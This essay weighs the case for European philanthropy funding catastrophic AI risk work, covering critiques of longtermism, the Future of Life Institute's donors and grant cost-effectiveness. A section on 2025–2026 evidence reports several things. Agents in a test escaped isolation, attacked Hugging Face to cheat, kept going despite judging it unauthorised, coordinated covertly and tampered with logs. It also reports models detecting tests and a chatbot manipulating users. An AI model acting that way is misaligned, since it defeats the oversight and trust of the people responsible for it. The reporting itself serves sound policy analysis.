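Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state that step most fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. In the subtitle, they urge readers not to focus on "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, and that future people matter. But it objects to making AGI the sole focus, and to the style of reasoning that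 leads people to do so.

One complaint is that discussion of superintelligence is deterministic. AlgorithmWatch argues that people start by guessing that it may arrive and end by planning as though it must. The public then debates how to align such a system with human values instead of whether anyone should build it, who should, and under what limits. AlgorithmWatch quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has said he is confident that the company knows how to build AGI, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that several trends would have to stop for business to continue as usual.

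This description fits some people in the field better than others. In the best-known public warning of 2023, an open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, a request that makes sense only if development is a choice.

AlgorithmWatch mainly objects to how some longtermists compare actions. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and these longtermists multiply the chance of preventing extinction by the number of people who could live afterwards. Suppose the future could hold ten trillion people and a grant cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. By this calculation the grant saves ten million lives, and a lawsuit that protects 100,000 benefit claimants looks trivial by comparison. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk. If the true figure is one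 in a billion, the grant saves 10,000 lives and the lawsuit may be the better choice.

AlgorithmWatch argues that such numbers hide ignorance and favour whatever is easy to model. It describes another route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its survival. AlgorithmWatch considers this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but says longtermists give it far less attention. It concedes that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

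The arithmetic also leaves out rights. AlgorithmWatch prefers the view that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a person's dignity. This is a serious objection to excusing surveillance or discrimination on the grounds that it slightly lowers the risk of extinction. It has less bearing on grants, because a foundation that funds tests of dangerous capabilities violates nobody's rights, and a rule against violating rights doesn't settle how a board should divide its budget between two permissible causes.

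AlgorithmWatch thinks that the two camps could in principle learn from each other, but that real dialogue is impossible while one of them uses a method that always puts extinction first. That may be true of a debate between philosophers. It is less of an obstacle for a foundation with several programmes, which can give a tenth of its digital budget to catastrophic risk without accepting a theory that would require it to spend the rest the same way.

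In the same paper, AlgorithmWatch argues that companies can worry about superintelligence without losing money in the near term, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and irrelevant if it kills everyone. Safety research, it adds, lets them look responsible and avoid questions about the damage they do now. AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism made the argument more sharply in April 2026, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The article begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking with calls for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry defends itself differently, by flooding the public with possible future risks.

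The European AI & Society Fund makes a similar argument in its 2026 article. It describes how Elon Musk became a trillionaire by persuading investors of a mission to spread consciousness to the stars, and how Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while the company warned that its Mythos model could upend whole economies. The fund's main worry had shifted from philanthropists with technology fortunes in 2023 to the stories the companies themselves told in 2026.

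### The Future of Life Institute's money

In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund wrote that large sums of Silicon Valley money going into effective altruism had helped to drive the "existential risk narrative", and that the new philanthropists tended to give founders more say and have fewer checks than traditional foundations. Its example was FLI, which it described as "largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation". FLI presents itself as a civil society organisation and attends many of the same policy meetings in Brussels as the fund's grantees. The fund predicted that many policymakers would mistake FLI's view for that of civil society and overlook groups that work on rights and social justice.

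FLI's finances contradict the claim about Musk. VICE World News reported that he gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show total contributions of about $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020. If that total includes all of Musk's first gift, the gift made up roughly three quarters of it, and "largely funded" would have been fair at the time. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a much larger donation, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million.

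| Period | Contributions to FLI | Main known sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $13.5 million | Musk ($10 million, given in 2015) |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | Buterin ($665.8 million); Musk ($4 million) |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | Lightcone Foundation (nearly all) |

Musk's two gifts come to about 2% of what FLI received up to the end of 2022. In 2022, the last full year before the open letter, FLI took in less than $22,000 in contributions, so it must have been spending earlier gifts, mainly Buterin's. The fund could have known that the claim was doubtful. *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Coulter, 2023), a Reuters article about the letter, first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor. Reuters corrected this to "a major" donor in early April 2023, about two months before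 the fund published its review.

Not all of the Buterin money turned into cash for FLI. The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2022 and 2023 show that it lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, and then paid out $372.7 million in grants. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor provided 99% of its revenue and that the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board FLI's executive director sits, gave it $45.2 million. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, also names Lightcone as the source of almost all gifts that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and that money of this kind covered the gap between income and spending in 2025. Lightcone therefore probably holds what is left of the gift, though the accounts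 do not state this.

The fund was wrong about the donor, but its broader criticism is partly right. FLI still depends on one fortune from the technology industry, though that fortune came from cryptocurrency, not AI. FLI says Buterin has no part in its decisions, and it refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, is one of its five directors.

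The complaint about weak checks also has some support. In 2022 FLI offered $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish far-right outlet Nya Dagbladet was setting up. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told VICE that the initial vetting had failed. Later checks revealed the outlet's extremism, and FLI withdrew the offer before paying anything.

The European AI & Society Fund predicted that policymakers would confuse FLI with the rest of civil society, but it cited no official who had. The mistake is plausible, because the German register classes FLI as a non-governmental organisation, as it would a digital rights group. FLI also spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, more than the fund awarded in new grants of all kinds in 2024. That imbalance would justify more money for the fund's grantees even if everything FLI says about AI were true.

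### Four claims and the best replies

Critics of catastrophic-risk funding often treat four claims as one: that catastrophe is unlikely, that it is too uncertain to act on, that others already pay for the work, and that the people who warn of it are compromised. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can hold one without the others.

**Catastrophe is unlikely.** Of the three organisations, AlgorithmWatch comes closest to saying this when it writes of "imagined catastrophes" and "low-probability extinction events", but it gives no estimate. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that some unnamed critics were blunter, accusing FLI of prioritising imagined apocalypses over racist and sexist bias. A related argument is that AI progress will stall. The EU AI Policy Monitor's *EU launches strategy to foster 'sovereign' AI ecosystem*, for example,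 suggests that capabilities may be levelling off.

AI capabilities have not levelled off. During security tests in 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems. The worry also does not depend on superintelligence, since a model that helps an amateur make a known pathogen would be dangerous enough. An unlikely risk can still deserve funding. A 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity amounts to about eight million expected deaths among people alive today. Because this calculation leaves out future generations, much of AlgorithmWatch's criticism of longtermist arithmetic does not apply to it, although the criticism of the 1% estimate does.

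AlgorithmWatch claims, or comes close to claiming, that catastrophic AI risk is too uncertain to act on. It contrasts the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials, with expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive. It also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate.

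They are right that there is no reference class for extinction from AI, and a foundation should distrust any argument that depends on an exact probability of it. But decision theory does not require frequencies. In the standard account, which the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1954, probabilities are degrees of belief, and people have to act on them whenever a situation is new. AlgorithmWatch relies on such a belief when it judges the chain of events it proposes, from rights violations to collapse, about as plausible as misalignment, since nobody has a frequency for that chain either. Uncertainty is also a reason to buy information. Paying testers to find out what a model can do costs little compared with most responses to a disaster, and the results are useful whichever side is right about extinction. AlgorithmWatch also wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", which is hard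 to reconcile with waiting until the probabilities are known.

**Others already fund AI safety.** AlgorithmWatch says that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", and cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had put into AI safety by 2023. The fund makes a similar complaint about Silicon Valley money. Neither concludes that European foundations need not fund this work, but a programme manager easily could.

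The contrast with the fund's own €13.6 million since 2020 is striking but exaggerated, because it compares a single European fund with a donor that works worldwide. A better reply is that the complaint about who pays is a reason for European foundations to join in. If a few donors with American technology fortunes choose which dangers researchers study and which policies they propose, European foundations that distrust those donors could reduce their influence by funding some of the work themselves.

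All three organisations argue in some form that the advocates are compromised, though they accuse different people. The fund's 2023 review criticises philanthropists, Kayser-Bril and the Bertelsmann team blame companies, and AlgorithmWatch blames both. AlgorithmWatch describes how a fellowship financed by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser in 2022 with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but it does not show that the adviser's advice was bad or that it helped any company.

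The AI industry is divided over safety regulation. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund that treats most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. If talk of catastrophe simply served the industry, its leaders would have less reason to pay for a campaign against the rules that follow from it. In Brussels, Google and Microsoft also lost arguments with FLI over the AI Act, according to NEWS.am, an Armenian outlet summarising Politico's reporting.

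White, who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, points out that Anthropic supports stricter regulation and presents its own product as the responsible choice, and sees the company's dispute with OpenAI as a contest between competitors. The EU AI Policy Monitor adds that dominant firms have an advantage when governments treat ever larger models as the future of AI. Warnings about catastrophic risk can therefore benefit some companies, particularly those that expect to cope with regulation more easily than their rivals.

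A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. A foundation that distrusts Anthropic or FLI can look at who else is worried. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report that followed an international scientific exchange on AI safety, had a steering committee of 14 members. One came from FLI and one from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. Most of the others work at universities and research institutes in Canada, the United States, China and Singapore, and one works for a Singapore government agency. Some members are interested parties, but Silicon Valley's money is unlikely to explain why all of them are concerned. AlgorithmWatch and the fund also have interests, since they seek grants for the work they recommend, but that is no reason to ignore them either.

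### Work that serves both purposes

The two camps differ less in practice than their quarrel suggests. In a footnote about job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, AlgorithmWatch says both companies are right to prioritize testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore already accepts the case for some of the misuse work that safety donors fund, though it doubts more speculative scenarios.

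The AI Act is the clearest shared interest. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping AI to better serve society* says the fund invests in groups that make sure Europe's AI rules are upheld. The fund's *Funders' briefing* asks other donors to help defend those rules against the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission launched in autumn 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The fund says the package reverses protections against high-risk uses of AI and weakens privacy.

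"High-risk" in the Act refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models are in a different part of the law. Stopping the Omnibus would therefore not directly make frontier models safer. It could help indirectly, because if the Commission meets little resistance when it reopens one part of a new law, it may be more willing to reopen others. The campaigners the fund supports also know how to read technical documents, file complaints and press regulators to act. They could use the same skills on a company that fails to report a serious incident with a frontier model.

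Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk also overlap on military AI. FLI's entry in the German lobby register lists only one specific proposal, a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Human rights groups have campaigned for such a treaty for years, and a foundation could support it under a human rights programme without taking a position on superintelligence.

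Some of the other work has an uncertain effect on catastrophic risk. Local campaigns against data centres may slow the training of larger models, or may only move it to another country. The Bertelsmann team wants public, decentralised infrastructure so that critical systems do not end up with a few private or state owners. Such infrastructure would also make it harder for one company or government to use AI to seize power. But if decentralisation comes to mean powerful models that anyone can download, nobody will be able to recall one that turns out to help with weapons.

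## The case that foundations are neglecting the gravest risk

Supporters of catastrophic-risk work ask where an extra million euros would do the most good, and conclude that at least some of Europe's philanthropic money should go to reducing the risks of frontier AI. A disaster involving the most capable models, they argue, could kill more people than all of AI's other harms, yet the field that works to prevent it is small. Few of them call election research or lawsuits over welfare algorithms a waste. By neglect they mean that funding is out of proportion to the risk, so a board can neglect it without ever having discussed it.

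### Scale, neglect and tractability

The comparison has three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a problem, for example in lives saved. Neglect is how little money and work already go to it. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Effective altruists often write the argument as a product:

good done per extra euro = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra euro)

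The three brackets stand for scale, tractability and neglect. The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because a donor can estimate each bracket separately and see which one affects the result most.

The midpoints of the ranges in Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy are about $600 million for AI safety and $12 billion for climate work. Another $10 million would increase AI safety funding by 1.7% and climate funding by 0.08%. If the two problems were equally large and equally tractable, the AI grant would do 20 times as much good. But a field can be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and the advantage would disappear if doubling AI safety funding solved only a twentieth as much of its problem as doubling climate funding would.

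Estimates of how little is spent on AI safety are also uncertain. In a fundraising paper, the AI Safety Research Fund puts safety funding at $110 million to $130 million a year, about a fifth of the total that Coefficient Giving's comparison implies. The two probably count different things. Coefficient Giving's estimate also leaves out spending by companies and governments, including the UK government's large testing institute. Any exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but both estimates are far below what philanthropy spends on climate.

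Supporters cite past grants as evidence that funders can make progress on the problem. Coefficient Giving funded LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that testers use to check new models for biological risks, and Epoch AI, whose data on AI trends the UK government has cited. It also funds MATS, which pairs young researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These results show that funding can produce tests, data and researchers, but they don't measure whether risk has fallen.

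Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it may be impossible to measure a fall in the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare, so funders have few failures to learn from, and if no catastrophe happens they cannot tell whether their grants were the reason. Environmental funders can measure carbon emissions or water quality, but AI safety funders have to use indirect signs, chosen according to their own theory of how a disaster would happen. Many also try to estimate what would have happened without the grant. If ten other teams are already pursuing an idea, funding an eleventh adds little, even if the eleventh makes the discovery.

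This objection is serious, but it also applies to some work that European foundations already do. The Bertelsmann Stiftung cannot prove that its scenarios of global disorder will prevent disorder, and Stiftung Mercator cannot show that its support for expertise on China has averted a crisis. A board can still agree beforehand on observable steps, such as a regulator adopting a test or a company changing a model.

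Worse, a grant could increase the risk. Research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the race to build stronger models. People in the field call this a capabilities externality. The best-known example is a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. According to Campos and Schiff, critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI progress. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from others, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's approach to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit central to the field, shut down one of its main programmes partly because it could not tell whether the programme had done more good than harm.

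A European foundation can avoid much of this danger by funding work that does not make models more capable, such as enforcing the AI Act or detecting new pathogens early. Grants for new training methods are harder to judge, so a board without technical advisers would do well to leave them until later.

### What the appeals ask donors to do

Coefficient Giving is seeking donors who can give at least $250,000 a year. It offers them a portfolio of recommended grants that matches their interests, and says these grants are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Such grants can be left for other donors because Good Ventures declines some, for instance to certain conservative policy groups, and because some organisations benefit from being seen to have other funders. The multiple is Coefficient Giving's own estimate, and it would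 probably shrink as new donors took up the best opportunities.

Coefficient Giving also wants other funders to correct its mistakes. It admits that it was slow to expand technical safety grants as models improved, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making such grants. When one donor provides so much of a field's money, its oversights affect the whole field. This is a good reason for a European foundation to choose its own grants rather than simply co-finance Coefficient Giving's.

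Tyler John, a programme officer at the Effective Institutions Project, addresses very wealthy donors in a guide that Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer* summarises. John argues that AI able to do everything humans can do may be only a few years away, and names three threats: loss of control, malicious use and extreme concentration of power. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five areas that donors should pay for:

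- alignment science, which aims to make AI follow instructions reliably
- technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check that countries comply with treaties
- defences against pandemics that AI helps to cause
- safeguards against concentrated power, such as audits of models
- people and infrastructure for the other four

John manages the fund, so the guide is also a prospectus for it. Some of its rhetoric is careless. For example, it describes AI as backed by seven companies that "account for 24% of global GDP", which cannot be their share of the world's output. The figure is probably their stock-market value as a percentage of annual global GDP.

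The fourth area is close to the European AI & Society Fund's concern with corporate power, though John worries that a company or government could use AI to take power permanently. A foundation could fund an audit of a frontier model for either reason, without first deciding how likely extinction is.

Campos and Schiff analyze the field and do not appeal for money, and their advice is mainly for people already in it. They recommend finding more donors, looking critically at the alliances with AI companies, involving the public, and repairing relations with AI ethics groups, which they consider more natural allies than the industry. They warn against dependence on a few rich donors and cite the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency business collapsed in 2022. European foundations could both broaden the donor base and help repair relations with the ethics groups, because they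 have steadier incomes and already fund many of those groups.

The essay *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* makes the more modest argument that anyone who sees a 25% to 60% chance of transformative AI within five years should also plan for it in their other programmes. For example, a foundation that funds ten-year education projects could check whether they would still make sense if AI changed the job market in five years. This would take staff time but require no AI grants.

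Even donors who accept the argument may worry that a small field will spend new money badly. Campos and Schiff report that funders struggle to hire and keep staff who can judge technical proposals, and that at most a few dozen people work on some promising lines of research. Early funders often had to back people without the usual qualifications because universities offered no courses in the subject. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the risk that overspending attracts "grifters" or distorts the field.

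The philosopher William MacAskill makes a case for waiting, because donors could do more once AI systems speed up research. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* reports that he estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give only 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The reply argues for giving more, because some preparations take years and the risk of pandemics and nuclear war may rise as AI advances. The argument about lead times is strong for physical defences and institutions, which no amount of money can build in a few weeks. The danger of wasting money is more a reason to start slowly than to stay out. A foundation that starts with a few hundred thousand euros a year is unlikely to distort a field of this size.

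### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns about AI had been "only theoretical until this year". More than 100 experts guided the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025. It reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence that models may supply knowledge novices lack, but not that a novice could make such a weapon, since obtaining materials may still be a barrier. The report also concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but that models had become better at recognising when they are being tested, so developers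 could miss dangerous abilities.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30. The models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and testers could get round every model's safeguards, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) notes that these were controlled tests, not real-world use.

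A year later, two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public can get from the models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee such models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

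The clearest warning about control of AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have worked in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and attacked outside systems, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that some tried to tamper with logs.

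The incident shows that present models can pursue a goal their makers did not intend, work together without permission and get past technical barriers. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain control. This incident did not meet that definition, because OpenAI's staff stopped the agents after a security alert on 19 July, though more than a week after the agents had rebuilt their message board. The company had reduced the safeguards for the test, and the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. The worry is what more capable agents might do in pursuit of a goal that matters more to them than a test result.

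None of this evidence gives a probability of catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. Foundations face a milder version of this dilemma because they can let a bad two-year grant expire, whereas a bad law can last for decades.

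### Why Europe is said to offer leverage

The main reason to spend in Europe is that the AI Act binds any company that sells its models in the EU, wherever it builds them. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, predicted in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that the EU's AI Office would become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. By contrast, the US and UK testing institutes relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's order of June 2026 on testing models before release covered their cyber capabilities, which are only part of the risk.

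The Act lets the Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand information, test models with help from outside experts and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that fixes a dangerous flaw to satisfy the Commission may well use the corrected model everywhere, because keeping two versions is expensive, so a European grant could also protect people in Brazil or India. But a company could instead release its newest model later in Europe, or add a safeguard only for European users. A flaw that appears during internal testing, as at OpenAI in July, could also cause damage before the model reaches any market.

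Founders Pledge says the AI Office has the mandate to enforce the rules but lacks the capacity. It describes the office and its US and UK counterparts as small teams that depend on outside expertise for their basic duties, though it gives no staff numbers. Founders Pledge raises money to fill this gap, so it has an interest in stressing it. But the general claim is plausible, because the office has to examine models built by companies with far more specialists and computing power than it has.

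Philanthropy can fill only part of the gap. A foundation can pay a laboratory to design tests, train people who may later join the office, or fund lawyers who file complaints, but it cannot make the Commission open a case against a powerful American company. If the main shortage is political will, better tests will have little effect. The EU may also put less of its own money into enforcement if donors pay for the work. Supporters can answer that public budgets take years to change while models improve within months, which justifies a grant until public funding catches up but not a permanent subsidy.

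### What a $500,000 grant is supposed to achieve

The largest of the five grants that Founders Pledge announced for early 2026, for example, was $500,000 for the Integrity Team of FAR.AI, a US research non-profit. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund provided $400,000, and donors in the Founders Pledge community provided $100,000. The total is close to what Stiftung Mercator pays AlgorithmWatch in a year.

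FAR.AI had already tested whether models would try to persuade users of harmful views. Google's Gemini refused direct requests concerning mass violence but would manipulate users into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The new grant pays FAR.AI to develop tests for a consortium that works on manipulation for the AI Office. The donors hope the office will use them to compare models, find any that fall short and require their providers to reduce the risk, so that every large company has to make the kind of correction Google made voluntarily.

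The Gemini result is good evidence that FAR.AI can find a flaw and that a company will respond. It is weaker evidence about the new grant, because Google made the change before any regulator was involved. The test also measured whether a model attempted to persuade people, not whether it succeeded. Google may have improved its model mainly on the topics FAR.AI had tested, which an independent team could check by testing the model on other topics.

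Manipulation is not the most obvious catastrophic risk. According to the International AI Safety Report, AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but real-world manipulation was not yet widespread. Founders Pledge is mostly concerned about later systems that are more intelligent, make more decisions for people and could also help cause mass harm. A board that chose by scale of harm might prefer to fund tests of whether models can help people with pathogens, because a model's answer could lead more directly to many deaths. Founders Pledge would probably reply that manipulation is more neglected, since other funders already pay for biological tests and Google was the only major company to track persuasion formally in its safety framework.

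Some invented numbers show how much the case depends on guesses. Suppose that a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $500,000 would save 100 lives. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people. To match the charity, the FAR.AI grant would have to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by one in eight million. A board might reason like this:

| Step | Guess |
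|---|---|
| A catastrophe on this scale would otherwise happen | 1% |
| It would depend on a model manipulating people | 1% |
| The AI Office uses the tests and would have had nothing similar without the grant | 10% |
| Enforcement based on the tests prevents the catastrophe | 1% |
| All four together | 1 in 10 million |

On these guesses, the grant saves 80 expected lives and does slightly worse than the charity. If the board raises any one of the 1% guesses to 10%, the grant saves 800 expected lives and does eight times as well as the charity. No evidence from 2025 or 2026 is precise enough to decide between the two results, so AlgorithmWatch's criticism of false precision fully applies here. The exercise is still useful because it identifies steps the board can investigate. The board could ask the AI Office whether it intends to use the tests, and ask other evaluators whether they are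 building the same thing.

Asking the second question would have shown that Founders Pledge also gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force that evaluates manipulation for the same office and deadline. The two grants account for about 60% of the $1.16 million in the announcement. The teams may complement each other, and two independent tests are more reliable than one. But if the office prioritizes other risks, both grants lose much of their value.

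The easiest defense of the grant does not require an estimate of extinction risk. A chatbot that talks people into supporting terrorism is harmful now, and European foundations that fund election research already worry about manipulation. The grant is therefore a better reason for European foundations to fund frontier AI testing than to accept the whole argument from scale.

### Who checks the work

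When a programme manager wants a second opinion on such a grant, the possible referees often know the applicants, the donors or both. Campos and Schiff describe close ties between people who build advanced AI and people who try to make it safe. Dario Amodei, for instance, led OpenAI's safety team before founding its competitor Anthropic. They warn that such ties may discourage donors from funding work hostile to the companies. They also note that the field often shares research on its own forums without formal peer review.

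The investigation of the July break-in is a recent example. Three people carried it out, spending a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had previously led technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. The third, Greenblatt, worked for Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving has funded. One of the three later called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

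None of this makes the findings wrong. OpenAI's own account matches them on the main facts, even though that account embarrasses the company, and few people outside this circle have the skills to read the reasoning of thousands of agents in a few days. The overlap is a bigger problem for grants than for incidents, because grants seldom leave logs that outsiders can check. If the donor, the adviser and the recipient share a theory of how AI could cause a disaster, they may all take the same output as proof of success.

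Outside foundations could reduce this problem without becoming AI laboratories. They could ask epidemiologists, computer security researchers or former regulators with no money from the field to review proposals, and pay another team to repeat important tests. They should also ask how testers will contain the models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after its own AI agents acted against real people, and that it resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Outside review would make each grant slower and more expensive, and some reviewers would reject the premise of the work along with the proposal. A foundation could limit these problems by asking reviewers a narrow question, such as whether a test measures what the applicant says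 it measures.

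## The case that institutional habits explain the gap

The simplest explanation for the lack of catastrophic-risk grants in Europe may be that most foundations never decided against making them. A foundation's programmes, budgets and staff largely determine which proposals reach its board, and at most foundations a proposal on catastrophic AI risk may never have got that far. If so, the arguments about present harms and the scale of a disaster made little difference, because few boards heard either.

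The explanation matters to people seeking money for this work because they need better arguments if a board has rejected the subject, but a proposal that fits one of its programmes if the board has never discussed it.

### Two rounds of interviews

The main evidence comes from two studies for the European AI & Society Fund. The fund, then called the European AI Fund, carried out the first in June and July 2021, interviewing staff at seven European grant-making foundations, including Adessium in the Netherlands and Compagnia di San Paolo in Italy, and at four American funders, including Open Philanthropy. None of the European foundations belonged to the fund. The interviewer asked when and why each foundation had started to work on AI, what it spent, whom it supported, how it judged success and whether it might join the fund.

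In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund put similar questions to 11 European foundations. Four of them had also taken part in 2021, and the two rounds together cover 14 European funders. The fund also studied public information about 32 other organisations and surveyed its own grantees, who answered voluntarily, in confidence and in no set format.

Both studies were about work on AI and society, and the published list of questions from 2021 does not mention catastrophic risk, so the findings apply to catastrophic risk only by inference. If staff find lawsuits over welfare software too technical, they will probably feel the same about testing a model's knowledge of pathogens. But the interviews cannot show that a board never considered catastrophic risk, because the interviewers did not ask about it.

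The fund was also looking for new members, which gave it a reason to describe obstacles as misunderstandings that more outreach could clear up. Interviewees may have found it easier to call a subject too complicated than unimportant. Many of the foundations the fund approached in 2023 did not reply. Those that did were probably more interested in technology than most, so the typical foundation may be harder to persuade than the interviews suggest.

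### How a subject stays off the agenda

The European grant-makers interviewed in 2021 had no programmes named after AI and funded work on it under broader titles. Adessium used "Public Interest", Schöpflin used "Economy & Democracy" and the Zeit-Stiftung used "Digital Rights". Several American funders had deliberately chosen broad titles so that they could spend on whichever part of technology policy mattered most, so a broad title is not an obstacle in itself. But it means that an applicant has to persuade someone who is responsible for a wider subject and will compare the proposal with others on that subject.

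By 2023 most of the foundations interviewed described their focus as democracy. The European AI & Society Fund traces the large number of democracy funders in Europe to the experience of Nazism, the Second World War and the rebuilding that followed. This history helps to explain which AI work foundations took up. Groups that study election disinformation or police surveillance can easily explain their relevance to a democracy funder, but a group testing whether a model can help make a pathogen has a better case with a health or science programme, whose staff may never have dealt with AI policy. Habit alone could therefore steer a foundation's grants towards rights and elections, even if nobody there had compared present harms with future ones.

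Small technology budgets, typically €1 million to €3 million a year, make it even harder for a new group to win funding. If 20 groups share €2 million, each receives €100,000 on average, and a grant to a new group may mean a cut for one that the programme manager already knows. The $500,000 that Founders Pledge arranged for FAR.AI's tests would take nearly half of a €1 million budget. In 2023 the fund found that foundations saw AI as competing with their existing priorities when the war in Ukraine, climate change and inflation were already straining their budgets.

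Some leaders also worried about losing focus. At a foundation that worked with young Muslims and against extremism, the interviewee saw technology in every part of the work, but the leadership hesitated to fund work on technology for fear that it would "dilute" the foundation's mission or that they would "get side-tracked". The fund replied that the foundation would only be updating its existing work. That argument is persuasive for online radicalisation, but much less so for loss of control, which has no particular connection to the young people the foundation worked with.

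Other interviewees called the field "too complicated" or "too technical". The fund replied that the social sciences and humanities can explain how technology affects society, and that foundations can hire consultants for the rest. One programme manager already planned to hire them. This is a good answer for most AI-and-society work but only partly right for catastrophic-risk work. A foundation needs specialist advice to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability measures anything useful, and independent advisers are scarce. A generalist would find it easier to assess legal and policy grants, such as those that press for enforcement of the AI Act.

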